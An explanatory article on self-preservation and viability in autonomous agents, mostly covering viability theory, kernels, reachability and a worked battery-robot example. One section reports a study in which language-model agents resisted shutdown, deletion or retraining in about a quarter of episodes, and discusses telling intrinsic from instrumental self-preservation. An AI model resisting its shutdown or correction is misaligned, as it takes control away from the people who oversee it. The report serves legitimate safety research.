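# Self-preservation and viability in learning autonomous agents

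## What does it mean for an agent to keep itself going?

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Warehouse robots, bacteria, and language models that send email or edit files through software tools are all agents. Any of them can stop for good, as when a battery runs flat, a cell dries out, or an administrator deletes a program and its memory. Researchers who study self-preservation want to know what keeps such a system running and how it comes to act in ways that keep it running. The subject began in physiology and in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. Machine learning researchers later took it up, and people who work on AI safety now care about it for separate reasons.

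### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and gets information from. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do that may change it. The agent often observes only part of the state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

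The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) represents the environment by a transition model, p(x′ | x, u), which gives the probability of reaching state x′ after taking action u in state x. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The agent learns by repeatedly observing the state, acting, observing the next state and the reward, and adjusting its policy so that actions with good long-run results become more likely.

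Survival appears nowhere in these definitions. A reward can count parcels delivered or games won, and an agent that maximises it will protect itself only if staying alive happens to yield more reward. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly, and treated death as a permanent state with reward 0. If no reward in life is negative, and the agent can get more than 0 by staying alive, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. Lowering every reward by the same amount normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but if it makes all the rewards in life negative, this agent takes the first fatal action it can find, because death's reward of 0 is now the highest available. Survival therefore needs a definition that does not depend on reward.

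### Essential variables and the viability region

The usual definition goes back to the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he noted that people can easily tell a live horse from a dead one, even though death destroys neither matter nor energy. He proposed that an animal stays alive as long as certain variables stay within physiological limits. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure *essential variables*, and Di Paolo (2006) lists body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as further examples. These variables tend to leave their limits together. Once a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

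Ashby also proposed a way to find these variables without knowing any physiology. An observer starts members of the species from many different conditions and watches how they change. A large disturbance to hair length eventually stops mattering, while a large disturbance to blood pressure grows until the animal has become something very different. Ashby admitted that the division is not sharp and settled for a rough order of importance. For a robot, battery charge and motor temperature are natural candidates.

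The *viability region* is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define this region in the joint space of agent and environment, where each point fully describes both. Only the essential variables determine whether a point is inside or outside the region. For example, an animal's position does not determine whether it is alive at that moment, although it may well determine what happens to its blood sugar an hour later.

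Someone has to specify the limits within which an agent counts as surviving. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby imagined a mouse escaping from a cat. A mouse with one ear still counts as living and a mouse in four pieces does not, but he acknowledged that the list of "living" states rests on what is practical and convenient. For an industrial plant, as for an organism, the acceptable range must be specified before regulation can be discussed. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, includes such conditions in an agent's basic profile, as operating conditions that the agent must maintain to do its job. He also separates invariant goals, which an agent must respect continuously and never completes, from transient goals such as charging a battery to 80%. Survival is an invariant goal, which an agent meets in practice by completing one transient goal after another.

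The line between agent and environment is also partly a choice. Ashby observed that when a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can be counted as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) places a body between the learning part of the agent and the world, so the battery is outside the part that learns. This is not a problem as long as the state still includes the battery's charge.

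Limits don't have to be sharp, either. In Yoshida's simulation, the agent's chance of surviving each step varies smoothly with its battery level and is highest when the battery is at 60 out of 100. His formula gives about a 20% chance per step for a full battery and under 3% for an empty one, so this agent can have too much charge as well as too little.

### A battery robot

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* has a much smaller example that makes the terms concrete. A robot collects empty cans, and its reward is the number it collects. At each step it searches for a can, waits for someone to bring one, or goes home to recharge, based on whether its battery is high or low. If it runs out of power while searching, someone has to rescue it. Without the cans and the rescuer, the robot's only problem would be to survive by keeping its battery charged.

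The battery robot lives on a line with a charging dock at one end. Its distance from the dock is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its charge is 1, 2 or 3, and charge 0 is death. At each step it waits or moves one place, under these rules:

| Position | Action | Distance afterwards | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock | Wait | 0 | 3 |
| At the dock | Move out | 1 | 1 less |
| Away from the dock | Wait | Unchanged | 1 less |
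| Away from the dock | Move in | 1 less | 1 less |
| Distance 1 or 2 | Move out | 1 more | 1 less |

Nothing is random, so a robot that leaves the dock with charge 3 always reaches distance 1 with charge 2. If it waits there for one step, its charge falls to 1. A robot that uses its last unit of charge on the step back to the dock is dead when it arrives.

Four distances and three charge levels make twelve living states, and death is a thirteenth state. The robot may start in any living state. Charge is the only essential variable, so the viability region contains all twelve living states. Distance still matters because the robot can recharge in only one place.

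### Dying and death

In models of this kind, death is an *absorbing state*, meaning that once the agent enters it, the agent stays there with probability 1 whatever action is chosen. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes death as the state in which an agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function. In much of reinforcement learning, the experimenter resets the environment when an episode ends, and the agent keeps what it has learned for the next one. Christov-Moore and colleagues reserve the word "mortal" for agents that face endings with no outside reset.

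If an agent's death is modelled as an absorbing state, one it cannot leave, then permanent shutdown counts as death but a temporary pause does not. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares an agent that engineers stop for repairs to a person in a coma. When the agent restarts, it can infer the gap in its experience from its observations before and after. Permanent shutdown leaves no later observations, and an agent built on the assumption that its interaction with the world never ends has no way to reason about it. A state can be absorbing for the agent even if someone else could reverse it. A technician might rebuild a dead robot from its parts, but nothing the robot can do in that state makes the repair more likely.

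McShaffrey and Beer distinguish dying from death. Dying takes time and happens inside the viability region, whereas death is the moment the agent crosses a limit. For the same reason, they object to equating death with the point at which a body reaches the temperature of its surroundings, since the organism died long before then. In the battery robot example, a robot at distance 3 with charge 1 is still alive because its essential variable is within limits. But it is dying, because waiting and moving in each use a unit of charge, and either one will take it past the limit.

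McShaffrey and Beer study equations that already include the agent's behaviour, so each starting point has exactly one fate. If the agent can choose its actions, its fate also depends on which policy it follows. A robot at the dock whose policy is always to drive outwards is on course to die in their sense, but it could save itself by standing still, whereas the robot at distance 3 with charge 1 would die whatever it did.

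Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent's integrity is compromised only when a terminal state has become inevitable under any policy. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a medical dead-end in much the same way, as a patient's condition from which a bad outcome is certain regardless of future treatment, and distinguishes it from the terminal state in which the outcome arrives. An agent can therefore be inside the viability region without being safe. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the agent in the region forever, and it can be much smaller than the region itself.

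### Three meanings of self-preservation

An observer who sees the battery robot return to its dock whenever its charge runs low might naturally call this self-preservation. The term can be used to make three different claims, and arguments about AI often switch between them.

The most modest claim is about behaviour. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an agent as self-preserving whenever it tries to block, postpone or undo its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its motive. They put language-model agents in conversations where a simulated person lets the agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept deletion. The behaviour appeared in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models.

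In the episodes with self-preservation, the agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. Zhang and colleagues stress that stated reasons may not be the real ones, but changing the scenario also suggests that motives vary. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, they resisted in 54%. It seems sensible to use "self-preservation" for the behaviour and to treat its cause as a separate question.

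An agent might keep itself going because something in it aims directly at survival. In homeostatic learning, the agent learns to reduce a *drive*, a number measuring how far the essential variables are from their preferred values. A designer can build in such a signal, and learning or selection might also produce a survival aim that nobody intended. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) describes the purest version, a "Type A" agent whose policy maximises the expected time it spends alive, with later steps counting for less.

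The other possible cause of self-preserving behaviour is the pursuit of a reward for something other than survival. Altman's "Type B" agent maximises such a reward and stays alive because a dead agent can't collect it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains the conduct of current AI agents in the same way.

Altman's central worry is that the two types can behave identically in most environments. A robot that wants charge (Type A) and a robot that wants cans (Type B) will both return to the dock. They behave differently if there is a single, very large prize at a spot from which no robot can return. The Type B robot may fetch it, while the Type A robot stays at home. Ordinary operation includes no such prize, so observing it would not reveal the difference. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, because lowering the drive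 for charge would not affect a Type B robot, which has no such drive.

### Which actions, and how to find them

Two questions arise for any agent with a viability region. Which actions keep it inside? And how can the agent find those actions?

The first question is about the world. Anyone who has the battery robot's table of rules can work out the answer by hand, and it is the same whether or not the robot ever learns it. The answer does depend on the robot's surroundings. Waiting at the dock restores the charge only because the dock has power, and without power, waiting there would be useless or worse.

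The second question is about what the agent knows and how it learns. Early builders mostly supplied the answer themselves. Yoshida's short history of the field begins with Ashby's homeostat, a machine that steadied its own state, and Walter's simple robots, which explored a room and recharged at a station. Later robots learned from rewards, but Yoshida complains that in almost all of this work the designers wrote the reward by hand, with no guarantee that an agent maximising it would survive. A learning robot does not have the table, so it has to discover that its charge drains when it is away from the dock, that the dock restores it, and how far it can safely go. Ordinary trial and error is risky because a robot that lets its charge reach 0 cannot try again.

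## From which states can an agent still survive?

*Viability theory*, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing in the 1970s, is the standard mathematics for this question. He had economies and societies in mind rather than robots. Aubin explained in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) that nobody can rerun an economy from a chosen starting point, or know its future surroundings or all the laws that connect the controls to the results. A precise forecast is therefore impossible, but it may still be possible to work out which courses of events can stay within acceptable limits and which must leave them. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, in *Viability Theory*, treat the same problem for uncertain systems in fields from biology and finance to robotics.

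### One state, several futures

The theory starts from a *constraint set*, K, which contains every acceptable state. For an agent that has to survive, K is the viability region. The dynamics give each state x a set of possible next states, F(x). An agent has several possible next states because it has several actions. If taking action u in state x leads to f(x, u), then F(x) contains f(x, u) for every available u.

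The battery robot's state is a pair (distance, charge). From (0, 3), at the dock with a full battery, the robot can wait and stay at (0, 3) or move out to (1, 2), so F(0, 3) contains those two states. In continuous time, Aubin similarly gives each state a set of possible velocities.

The viability kernel contains the states from which the agent can stay in K forever. Nobody can check an infinite future directly, so *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses a definition that requires checking only one step ahead. A set D is a *viability domain* if every state x in D has at least one possible next state in D, or F(x) ∩ D ≠ ∅. An agent that starts in D can therefore stay there forever by choosing such a next state at each step. The kernel is the largest closed viability domain inside K.

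*Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) also defines a stricter property, universal safety, which requires every possible course to stay in K, rather than at least one. No state of the battery robot has this property, because the robot can always leave its dock, or stay away from it, and wait until it dies.

The *regulation map* gives, for each state in the kernel, the actions that lead to another state in the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) records the same information as a set of state-action pairs. An agent that always picks its actions from the map survives, provided the model is right. If it ever picks any other action, it leaves the kernel and will fail in finite time, whatever it does afterwards. Aubin noted that regulation is more flexible and more robust in states where the map offers more actions.

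### Avoiding failure without a goal

Optimal control, the older theory of choosing actions over time, assigns a cost to every course the system might take and looks for the one with the lowest cost. Aubin noted that this presupposes a decision-maker who controls the system, enough information about the future to calculate the costs, and a plan fixed at the start, even if some of its steps are conditional. Viability theory needs no cost, reward or target, and only rules out courses that break the constraints.

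Viability theory does not rank the behaviours that keep an agent alive, so a battery robot that waits at its dock forever satisfies it as well as one that makes regular trips. A designer who wants the robot to do something useful can add a reward and let the robot maximise it using only actions in the regulation map.

Liniger and Lygeros did this with miniature race cars. Their planner generated many short trajectories, threw out those that left the track, and chose the one that made the most progress. The chosen trajectory often ended in a state from which the car could not stay on the track. They therefore restricted the planner to trajectories that remained in the viability kernel. As long as the model matches the car, the planner can then always find a next move. It also has fewer candidates to examine, and early results suggested that this cut its computing time on the track by a factor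 of ten.

Despite this contrast, the two theories are connected. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) shows how to turn an optimal control problem into a viability problem by adding a variable that tracks how much more cost the agent may incur. The viability kernel is the set of combinations of state and remaining allowance from which the agent can continue without the allowance falling below zero. The smallest sufficient allowance in each state is the optimal cost.

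### Deleting the doomed states

*Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (1990) gave an early algorithm for finding the kernel. The version that Liniger and Lygeros describe is short:

K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = the states x in Kₙ for which F(x) ∩ Kₙ ≠ ∅

The procedure starts with all the live states and deletes each one from which every action leads outside the remaining set. These deletions may leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so the procedure repeats until a round deletes nothing. For the battery robot, this takes four rounds, the last of which deletes nothing.

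| Round | States deleted (distance, charge) | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | 12 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) | Every action uses the last unit of charge | 9 |
| 2 | (2, 2), (3, 2) | Every action leads to a state deleted in round 1 | 7 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | Waiting leads to (3, 2) and moving in leads to (2, 2) | 6 |
| 4 | None | | 6 |

The six remaining states are those where the charge is at least the distance plus 1. The robot needs one unit for each step home and one more to be alive when it arrives.

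On a finite set of states the procedure must stop, since every round except the last removes at least one state. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* bounds the number of deletions by the number of states in K. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result is also correct. If the agent can remain forever within some set of states, all of those states are present at the start. Each has an action leading to a state in the set, so a round that begins with the whole set present deletes none of it. The procedure therefore never removes a state from which the agent could have survived. When it stops, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the agent can survive from any of them.

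The round in which the algorithm deletes a state also limits how long a robot in that state can survive. A robot in a state deleted in round 2 can survive for at most two more steps, and one at (3, 3) for at most three. If the dock lost its power and waiting there used charge as it does elsewhere, the algorithm would delete all twelve states. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* covers this case. When the kernel of a bounded, closed region is empty, every course eventually leaves the region, but some starting states have the longest "life expectation". If the dock had no power, these would be the four states with full charge, from which the robot could survive for three steps.

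### A full battery can be too late

A robot at distance 3 from the dock with charge 3 has a full battery but is doomed. Even if it heads straight home, it passes through (2, 2) and (1, 1) and dies as it reaches the dock. McShaffrey and Beer call points like (3, 3) transiently viable because they lie inside the limits, but the course that starts there ends in death. A robot at the dock with charge 1 is safe, because it only has to wait. An alarm that monitors only the essential variable, charge, would go off for the robot at the dock but not for the one at distance 3.

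The regulation map for the six safe states is small enough to write out.

| State | Actions that keep the robot in the kernel |
|---|---|
| At the dock, charge 1 or 2 | Wait |
| At the dock, charge 3 | Wait or move out |
| Distance 1, charge 2 | Move in |
| Distance 1, charge 3 | Wait or move in |
| Distance 2, charge 3 | Move in |

At the edge of the kernel, where the charge is exactly the distance plus 1, a robot away from the dock must move toward it immediately. A robot that leaves the dock with a full battery reaches this edge after one step, at (1, 2), so it has to turn back with two thirds of its charge remaining. It can survive from distance 2 only if someone places it there with a full battery.

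Aubin described a similar pattern in general terms. A system well inside its limits can keep its present control, but at the boundary it must find a control that turns it back. If it can't, it dies unless something widens the limits, as a larger battery would. Aubin's account assumes that the state moves continuously, but an agent that moves in steps can jump over the edge of the kernel without ever being on it. At (1, 3) the robot still has two safe actions, but if it moves out, it lands at (2, 2) and can no longer survive. It therefore has to check where an action leads, not just whether its present state is comfortable.

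### Too many cells

A real robot's position, speed and charge vary continuously, so the usual approach is to divide the state space into a grid and run the algorithm on the cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, judged grid methods impractical beyond three or four variables.

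They tried to avoid this by splitting a system into smaller parts and computing a kernel for each, and they gave an example of how this can go wrong. Two variables must each stay between −1 and 1. A single control u, also between −1 and 1, acts on both. The first variable changes at rate x₁ + u and the second at rate x₂ − u. Suppose both variables are at 1. Setting u to −1 stops the first from rising, and setting u to +1 stops the second, but no value of u stops both from rising. Combining the separate kernels therefore makes the safe set too large. Splitting gives the exact answer if the parts don't influence each other, each has its own independent control, and the limits on one don't depend on the other.

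Other systems have a structure that makes the whole grid easier to handle. In the monotone systems that Sonmez and colleagues study, each variable has a direction in which a change never makes matters worse. For a car following another, a longer gap, a lower speed and a faster car in front are all improvements. The safe cells in any column of the grid then form an unbroken run, and the computer needs to store only where the run ends. The battery robot works the same way, since extra charge never hurts. Its entire kernel can be described by the minimum charge at each distance, which is 1, 2 and 3 at distances 0, 1 and 2 respectively, while no charge is sufficient at distance 3.

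Sonmez and colleagues find each column's threshold by binary search and process all the columns in parallel. They computed safe sets on three-variable grids of 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. That is fast enough to recompute a coarser safe set while a vehicle is moving, but the method reduces storage by only one dimension and doesn't help with systems that lack the ordering.

### Errors on the wrong side

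A grid is also an approximation. Each cell stands for infinitely many states, some of which may be safe and others unsafe. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that a kernel computed on a grid can be too large in some places and too small in others, and so may count unsafe states as safe. For an agent that relies on the map, this error is much worse than the opposite one, which only makes the agent turn back early.

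Liniger and Lygeros dealt with the problem by assuming that the rounding error always takes the least favourable value, as engineers do with unknown disturbances when they compute kernels. Their guarantee then covers the states around each safe grid point as well as the point itself. In simulation and on the real track, the cars drove more safely but lapped slightly slower.

Tabbara and colleagues obtain guarantees at any grid resolution. For each cell and action, they calculate a box that contains every state the agent could reach in one step, and count every cell that the box touches as a possible successor. Assuming the worst successor each time gives a lower bound on how safe the cell is, and assuming the best gives an upper bound. They use the two bounds to sort the cells into certainly safe, certainly doomed and undecided, then split the undecided cells and repeat the calculation.

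In one test, a simulated car that moved at constant speed and could only steer had to avoid a round obstacle and stay inside a square. On a grid of 1,728,000 cells, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as doomed, leaving about 17% undecided. Simulations were then run from a random state in every certified-safe cell, and none failed in 1,000 steps. In harder tests, where the system also had to reach a target, the method classified 88.0% to 97.7% of the state space for systems with two to four variables. With five variables, it ran out of memory after classifying 11.5%. The guarantees are sound, but the method can handle hardly more variables than earlier methods could.

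### Replacing the grid with a neural network

To get past that ceiling, researchers have turned to *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a related theory that gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the agent's present margin, positive while it is within its limits and zero or less once it has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible from x onwards, and it satisfies

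V(x) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) ).

The agent can survive from x if V(x) is above zero. For the battery robot, with charge as the margin, V is the charge minus the distance for states in the kernel and 0 for all others. A neural network can learn to approximate V from sampled states, without storing a grid.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on problems with up to 80 variables, working backwards from the end of a fixed period one time interval at a time. In one problem, a simulated drone with 13 variables had to fly through a gate while keeping within speed limits. The network classed 3.73% of the state space as safe. A statistical test could certify 3.65% as a region where at most 1% of starts fail, but it could certify no such region for two rival methods. The safe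 share is small mainly because gravity makes the drone break the vertical speed limit from most random starting states. The kernel may therefore fill only a small part of a viability region.

Networks can overestimate or underestimate the value, and standard training penalises both errors equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepReach, an established method, on a simulated chase between two aircraft, described by six variables. DeepReach overestimated the value at about half of all states and called 1.2% of the unsafe states safe. ConDR trains the network to keep its estimates below the true value by a small margin, ε, which reduced the share of unsafe states called safe to 0.06%. The training also needs a term that pushes the estimates up, because without one the network learned to call every state unsafe, which avoids dangerous errors but makes the estimates useless.

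Givens and colleagues then let each network override a simple controller whenever it classified the state as unsafe. In a nine-variable problem with three vehicles, collisions fell from 12.6% of runs with DeepReach to 4.2% with ConDR. For a 13-variable drone, they fell only from 8.1% to 5.2%. Nobody had verified that those starting states were safe, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. In the aircraft chase, the starting states were known to be safe, but 7.8% of ConDR's runs against the toughest opponent still ended in a collision. The proof that ConDR's safe set contains no unsafe states applies to an exact solution of its equations, which a trained network only approximates.

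Both methods also look ahead only for a fixed period. In the battery robot example, stopping the deletion algorithm after two rounds gives exactly the states from which the robot can survive two steps, and these still include (3, 3). A finite horizon counts some doomed states as survivable unless it is long enough for the agent to fail from every doomed state.

### When nobody has the rules

All of this assumes that someone knows the dynamics. The deletion algorithm worked on the battery robot because the table of rules gave the result of every action. A mistake in the table would have produced a wrong kernel with no sign of the error.

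A safety margin gives some protection against model error. Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than their model assumed. ConDR's collision rate held steady until the speed error was about as large as ε, then rose. A larger ε allowed for larger errors but made the safe set less accurate, roughly in proportion.

Feng and colleagues used no equations in a racing problem. Their network received a 128-by-128 overhead image of the track along with the car's own motion, and nobody could write down rules for how the pixels would change. It learned instead from a simulator, which is still a model, but one in which crashes do no damage. Transferred to a small physical car on a track it had not been trained on, the network supervised a reckless controller for ten laps without a collision. Without supervision, the same controller hit something three times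 in the first lap.

*DARSY* (2026) needs only a record of transitions (state, action, next state). From this record it computes a policy and a lower bound on the policy's probability of success, at a confidence level the user chooses. The bound relies on the assumption that nearby states have nearby successors, which fails at a cliff edge. It applies to tasks that an agent can finish, so it is better suited to certifying a safe trip than indefinite survival.

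An agent that gathers its own data has to stay alive while doing so. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines the kernel to the region where a learned model's predictions have low uncertainty. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) starts with a few controls known to be safe and expands the set as data comes in.

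## Which actions help in every state, and which only under certain conditions?

The battery robot's surroundings never change. Its dock always has power, so its regulation map, once worked out, stays correct. Most agents' surroundings do change. A dock can lose power or a food supply can fail, and an action that used to keep the agent alive may then kill it.

Some actions help whatever the surroundings are doing. To define them, let S(u, e) be the agent's chance of surviving the next step if it takes action u while the environment is in state e. Let u₀ be a default action, such as doing nothing. Then u is an *unconditional action* if

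S(u, e) > S(u₀, e) for every environmental state e under consideration.

An action is a *conditional action* if it beats the default in some of the states under consideration but not in others. Waiting at the dock is conditional if those states include a power failure.

### Calm and storm

Suppose the weather at each step is calm or stormy with equal probability, whatever it was before. The agent can idle, forage or shelter.

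| Policy | Survival per step in calm | Survival per step in storm | Average | Survival over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always idle | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4% |
| Always forage | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Always shelter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 36% |
| Forage in calm, shelter in storm | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 60% |

The last column is the average raised to the 20th power. Relative to the default of idling, sheltering adds 10 percentage points in both calm and storms, so it is unconditional. Foraging adds 15 points in calm but subtracts 5 in a storm, so it is conditional.

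Sheltering helps in every state but isn't always the best action. Foraging is perfectly safe in calm weather, so an agent that always shelters gives up 5 points at every calm step. Over 20 steps, this loss accounts for the whole difference between 36% and 60%.

Whether an action is conditional also depends on what the agent would do otherwise. For an agent that would otherwise forage, sheltering is conditional because it helps in a storm but does harm in calm weather.

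### One action for all states, or one for each

Always sheltering works because sheltering is good in every state, which logicians write as ∃u ∀e ("there is an action u such that, for all states e, u is good in e"). Watching the weather works as long as every state has some good action, written ∀e ∃u. The first claim implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first, because the good action may differ from state to state. An agent can choose an action that is good in every state without knowing which state it is in, but if each state needs its own action, the agent has to find out.

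Viability theory has a kernel for each case. It adds a disturbance v, which the agent doesn't control, so the next state is g(x, u, v). *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) describes a game in which Ursule tries to drive a system into a forbidden target and Victor tries to keep it out forever. The *discriminating kernel* contains the states from which Victor can always succeed if he is allowed to reply to each of Ursule's moves. The paper's algorithm adds a condition to the deletion procedure, so that a state stays in the set only if, for every disturbance v, some action u leads to a state that is still in the set.

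Reversing the order gives the *leadership kernel*, in which the same action u must lead to a remaining state for every disturbance v. Liniger and Lygeros explain that the controller has access to the current disturbance in the discriminating kernel but not in the leadership kernel.

Suppose a robot stands on a ledge one place wide. At every step, a gust pushes it one place left or right while it moves one place either way or stays put. If the robot sees which way the gust will push, it can step against it and stay on the ledge forever, so the discriminating kernel is the whole ledge. The leadership kernel is empty because a robot that must choose its move before it knows the gust's direction will fall if it guesses wrong.

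If the ledge is widened to three places, a robot that stays put in the middle and steps towards the middle from either edge never falls, whichever way the gusts blow. It needs no information about the wind to survive, so both kernels contain all three places.

In discrete time, whichever of the control and the disturbance is chosen second has an advantage, because it can depend on the first choice. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, give any such advantage to the disturbance to keep their estimate of the safe set cautious. In continuous time the order matters less, because a controller that monitors the state detects the effect of a disturbance immediately and can respond arbitrarily fast.

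*Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) compares a player who can adapt to the opponent's control with one who must commit to a control first. Adapting is never worse than committing, and the two are equally good under Isaacs' condition. This condition holds, for example, when the two players' pushes add up and the payoff depends only on the state. The pushes also add up in the ledge example, but the robot there moves in steps and can't correct its position before it falls.

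The appropriate kernel depends on whether the agent can sense a disturbance before it acts. Liniger and Lygeros could use the discriminating kernel for their grid's rounding error because their cars could measure their position within a grid cell, which indirectly gave the error. The leadership kernel would be appropriate for wind that a sensor detects only after the wind has moved the vehicle.

### Planning without looking

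Researchers in AI planning arrived at the same distinction separately. Their agents usually have to reach a goal rather than survive indefinitely, but they face the same problem of not knowing the state. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines a *conformant* plan as a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, whatever the actions' uncertain effects turn out to be. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) obtains *contingent* planning by adding a sensor model, a function that gives the agent's observation after each action in each state. The plan can then branch on what the agent observes.

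In a standard puzzle, a bomb is in one of two packages. Dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb, but dunking either package clogs the toilet, which may already be clogged. Flushing clears it. The agent has to defuse the bomb and leave the toilet clear. It can do this without finding out where the bomb was, by flushing, dunking one package, flushing, dunking the other and flushing again. Each dunk helps only if the bomb is in that package, but the whole sequence works in every case. Actions that help only under certain conditions can therefore form a plan that works in every state, as long as the ones that turn out to be useless do no lasting harm.

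Sometimes no fixed sequence of actions works from every possible starting state. In *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a security robot must make sure that a window is locked, and knows only that it is not open. Flipping the lock secures the window if it was unlocked, but unlocks it if it was already locked. The robot can't push the window up first to reach a known position, because a locked window doesn't move, so no fixed sequence works from both starting states. If the robot checks the window and flips the lock only if necessary, it succeeds from either. Checking changes only what the robot knows about the window. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* states more generally that planners with sensing can solve problems that conformant planners cannot.

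Planning can take a lot of computation even for an agent that can't observe its state. According to *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014), such an agent's plan, called a conformant plan, must work from every possible starting state, and even checking one can be hard. The usual method tracks a *belief state*, the set of all states the agent could be in. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states and about 2¹⁰²⁴ belief states. *Answer Set Planning* notes that small benchmark problems can begin with 1,024 possible states and need plans of 50 steps.

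Contingent plans have a different problem. They branch on future observations, and according to *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014), a complete plan for all of them can be too large to be practical. Twenty steps of calm or stormy weather have over a million (2²⁰) possible histories. In the calm-and-storm example, only today's weather affects today's choice, so a two-line rule covers every branch. But if the agent also had reserves that ran down, today's best action could depend on how it had fared so far.

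### Why conditional actions take more learning

A population of agents or a designer can learn that sheltering beats idling without recording the weather, by counting how often each action ends in survival and comparing the two averages. A single agent can't do all the counting itself, since it can die only once. Sheltering comes out 10 points ahead whether a tenth, half or nine tenths of the steps are stormy. An unconditional action has an advantage in every state, so its average advantage is positive for any mix of states.

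This comparison assumes both actions were tried in the same mix of states. A medicine that helps every patient can look harmful on average if doctors give it mainly to people who are already dying. An agent avoids this problem if it chooses its actions at random while learning.

The average benefit of foraging, by contrast, depends on the weather. If a fraction q of the steps are stormy, foraging beats idling by 0.15 − 0.20q. That is a gain of 5 points when half the steps are stormy, but a loss when more than three quarters are. An agent that learned to forage in a mild place and then moved to a very stormy one would do better to idle.

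If this agent learns only how well each action does on average, it can't get beyond 36%, because no single action does better than sheltering. To reach 60%, it needs a cue that distinguishes calm from storm, and it has to learn which action to take for each value of the cue. With three actions, it has only three constant policies to compare, but there are nine ways to assign an action to each of two cue values, and 59,049 ways with ten cue values.

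Splitting the data by weather also leaves less of it for each comparison. As a rough test, suppose the learner requires the gap between two survival rates to be twice its standard error. It then needs about 70 tries of each action to show that sheltering beats idling. To show that foraging beats sheltering in calm weather, it needs about 76 calm-day tries of each, because the gap is only 5 points. If the agent can't choose its weather, getting those calm-day tries takes about 150 steps per action. With ten equally common kinds of weather, each kind would supply only a tenth of the data.

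A learned mapping also goes wrong if the cue's meaning changes. An agent that has learned to forage under clear skies might move to a place where clear skies come with storms and clouds with calm. It would then shelter in calm and forage in storms, so its average chance of survival would be 0.875 per step, or 7% over 20 steps. It would do much better to ignore the sky and always shelter. With a sensor that is only sometimes wrong, survival over 20 steps is between 7% and 60%.

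### What counts as every state

Whether an action is unconditional depends on which states are considered. Suppose floods can also occur, and that an agent survives a flood with probability 0.40 in its shelter and 0.85 if it idles in the open. Sheltering is then a conditional action, even if floods occur on only one step in a thousand. Floods that rare barely change the averages, and sheltering has a higher average than idling until floods make up more than 18% of steps. Averaging can therefore find an unconditional action but can't show that it is unconditional, because an action that helps in every state except a rare one produces nearly the same data.

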